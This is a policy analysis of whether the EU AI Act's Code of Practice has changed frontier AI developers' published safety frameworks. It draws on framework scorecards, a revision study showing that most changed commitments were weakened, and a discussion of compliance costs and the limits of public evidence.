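In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for precedents for the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

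But a relevant passage doesn't prove that a company does what the measure requires, and Stelling and colleagues said their report was not a guide to legal compliance. Also, if five of fifteen companies already had a practice, it would still be new to the other ten.

A second study, by an overlapping team, gives a better idea of where precedent was thin. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores don't measure compliance with the Code. The median was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Several of the weakest areas are ones that the Code covers:

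- most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks
- every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept
- the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%
- seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit

The Code probably called for the most new work on unforeseen dangers and on independent checks inside companies, and less on weapons and hacking, which existing frameworks already concentrated on.

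The frameworks themselves did not originate with the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and most other companies followed after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers voluntarily pledged to write them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which had announced them that year. The drafting of the Code may have encouraged some of these, but the Seoul pledges explain the timing just as well.

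### Signatories compared with Meta

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is that year's broadest comparison, covering nine companies and 37 indicators with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies. The Institute showed them the relevant measures of the Code as background but didn't ask them to grade compliance with it.

The table gives each company's grade for its safety framework, along with what its documents contain on two of the Code's measures.

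| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Grade | Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) | Harm it wants to prevent (Measure 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | Threat models in risk reports every three to six months | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | A causal path to severe harm, which an internal group reviews; no method named | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
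| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm; no method named | "Severe" harm, with no figures |
| Meta | No | C− | Workshops with experts, then new tests for any new scenario | A list of catastrophic outcomes, with no figures |
| xAI | Yes | D | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon; nothing for other risks | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage |

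Meta describes its risk modelling method in more detail than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and covers more risks than xAI. Three of the four signatories give figures for acceptable risk, and Meta doesn't. But the figures are hard to compare, since OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths and Anthropic's at 50. They also define only which harms count, without the probability that a limit on risk needs. Two companies could both promise to prevent 50 deaths while one accepted a yearly chance of 1% and the other a chance of 0.001%.

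The difference is even smaller for audits. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no mention of internal or external audits in Meta's or xAI's framework. The 2026 panel criticised both companies for the same omission, although xAI had by then promised to follow a chapter of the Code that calls for an internal audit function or something similar.

Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code's signatories must address, while the panel noted that Meta had left out manipulation evaluations. This contrast is consistent with the Code having an effect, but a comparison of two companies is weak evidence. OpenAI's public framework provides no further evidence because it dates from April 2025, before the Code was final.

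Mistral, which signed the whole Code, came last of the nine overall and has no public framework, though it may have sent one to the AI Office. Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose since the previous edition, from D to D+. Signing is therefore a poor guide to what a company publishes.

### How the frameworks have changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, covering 710 commitments in 12 revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments.

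Zhu's counts make it possible to compare signatories with Meta. These are the revisions that five of the developers published in 2026:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
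| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

(The Korean company Naver also revised its framework, but its earlier version survives only as a summary, which makes the comparison unreliable.)

The four signatories changed 123 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or moved 95 of them (77%). Meta changed 24, and weakened, removed or moved 11 of them (46%). Meta also added 57 commitments, slightly more than the four signatories added in total.

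This is some evidence against the idea that signing the Code makes companies promise more. It doesn't show that Meta is now the safer company, because counting commitments gives each one equal weight. A pledge to stop development at a dangerous point may matter more than 20 promises about procedure, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges.

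Signatories have to attach a changelog to each new version, describing how and why the Framework changed. Zhu checked whether each company's public account of a revision explained each change. For 30% of material changes, the account didn't even mention the general area that had changed. For another 34%, it named the area but didn't explain the change. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, and in the same revision removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI research.

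By the same standard, companies gave no clear public explanation for 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

In Zhu's figures, the share of unexplained changes rose from 56% before August 2025, when the EU duties began, to 68% afterwards. The earlier group contains only two revisions, so the increase may mean nothing, but there is no sign that the duties made companies more open. A vague changelog may be enough to comply, because a company can describe "how" a document changed without listing each change.

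The study's obvious weakness is that language models did most of the coding and no second person checked it independently. All of them were Claude models, made by Anthropic, whose own frameworks were among those studied. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 cases, the main rates moved by a few percentage points and most changes were still weakenings. Only a large error would reverse that result, so most changes probably were weakenings, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

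### Is the Act the reason?

The influence of EU law on companies' safety documents is clearest in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework uses the term "systemic risk", sets risk tiers with safety margins, and refers to "serious incidents", all of which come directly from the Act or the Code.

But the document also matches parts of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both use the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Anthropic's promise to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change follows the law's wording almost exactly, according to Zhu. The first version appeared in December 2025, four months after the EU duties began and a few weeks before California's did. Some of the vocabulary comes from the EU, but Anthropic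 probably finished the document when it did because of California's deadline.

California's SB 53 could also explain many of the other changes. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risks of using AI inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta must comply with both SB 53 and Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code, so nobody can say which of them led to its 57 new commitments.

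Legal duties might have contributed to the weakening. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to delete promises the law doesn't require. Anthropic's 2026 revision partly fits this pattern, because the company moved its commitments on security audits from its main policy to the compliance document. Competition is at least as good an explanation for the weaker pause pledges, since some of the companies made them depend on what their competitors do.

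The strongest sign of an effect comes from Article 53 of the Act, which is separate from the systemic-risk duties and requires a public summary of training data. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 such summaries, with many providers having added theirs since the previous count. It estimated that about a third of the required summaries were still missing. So companies do respond to a deadline when they must publish something and anyone can check whether they did, but the four duties on systemic risk mostly don't allow that kind of public check.

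Outside testing is harder to credit to the EU. OpenAI says it had tested its models extensively "for years" before it endorsed the Code. The agreements with embedded evaluators in late 2026 came after that summer's break-ins. The break-ins are a more obvious cause than the Code, which companies had signed a year earlier.

A model's late release in Europe, or its absence, wouldn't be clear evidence of the EU rules' effect either. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under export-control rules, within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. European customers who couldn't get these models might have blamed EU rules for the US restrictions.

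Companies have at least kept talking to the regulator. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined the signatories' taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). Attending meetings is a change in behaviour, but it takes little effort.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine companies for breaking the rules. Its findings therefore can't show how companies will respond to enforcement.

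### What only the AI Office can see

The best evidence would be in the Model Reports, which signatories send to the AI Office but don't have to publish in full. Comparing reports from 2025 and 2026 could show whether companies now test for longer, use more outside evaluators or leave wider safety margins. Most importantly, it could show whether an assessment ever led a company to change its release plans.

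Public system cards are a partial substitute, but each company chooses what to include. A gap may mean that the company didn't run a test, or only that it didn't publish the result. This problem affects the whole *AI Safety Index*, because its experts had to rely on what the companies disclosed. They found no human uplift trials for any of the flagship models they assessed, for example, but companies may have run trials without publishing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that there have been few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, because public information is scarce, most frameworks are recent, and there are no standardised audits.

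The AI Office could publish yearly totals without revealing secrets, such as how many Model Reports it received, how many risks were tested by outside evaluators, and how often companies added safeguards or delayed a release after an assessment. As Zhu points out, it also receives every new version of a signatory's Framework, so it could measure unexplained changes itself.

### Does the Code only write down existing practice?

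Critics can use the July 2025 study to argue that the Code turns what companies already did into law and adds paperwork. Even AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, which supports the Code, describes the Framework as similar to companies' existing safety policies. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the Code also doesn't settle who decides what counts as the "state of the art". The leading companies could therefore end up setting their own legal standard.

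A law that only made every company match the best existing practice would still demand a lot, because most of the industry lacks practices that some companies have already adopted. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%.

The other reply is that companies can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, as the weakened pause pledges show. The think tank interface (2025) argues that the Code, unlike the Seoul pledges, gets its weight from its link to binding law. But this advantage depends on the Commission objecting when a signatory weakens its Framework, and there is no public sign that it has done so. Until it does, the critics' complaint about paperwork stands, though they are wrong that existing practice would have been enough.

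### Does it burden European developers?

The second criticism is that the rules cost too much, especially for European companies trying to catch up, and slow down releases. Companies pressed the EU in 2025 to pause enforcement for two years, according to Verfassungsblog (2025).

The systemic-risk duties don't apply to most European developers, because they don't have a model in that class. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The office would then seldom contact small companies.

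The cost is more serious for a European company that does reach the frontier. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that an extra report is fairly cheap for a developer that already writes model cards and safety cases, though it didn't measure the time, staff or money required. A company without those documents has to start from nothing. If compliance took 15 specialists at €150,000 a year each, it would cost €2.25 million a year, which is about 0.01% of turnover for a company with €20 billion and 2.25% for one with €100 million. The Code's reliefs for smaller companies reduce this difference but don't remove it.

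The Code doesn't make a company wait for approval, and the company can do much of the testing while it is still training and refining the model. A company that already tests thoroughly should therefore lose little time. One that would otherwise have tested very little will lose several weeks, a delay the Code's drafters intended.

Neither side has measured the effects it claims. No one seems to have published a figure for what compliance costs a provider, or a study linking the duties to fewer or less serious incidents. The case for the rules rests on the size of the harms they might prevent. That is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but the case would be more persuasive if the AI Office could name one release that a company changed because of the rules.
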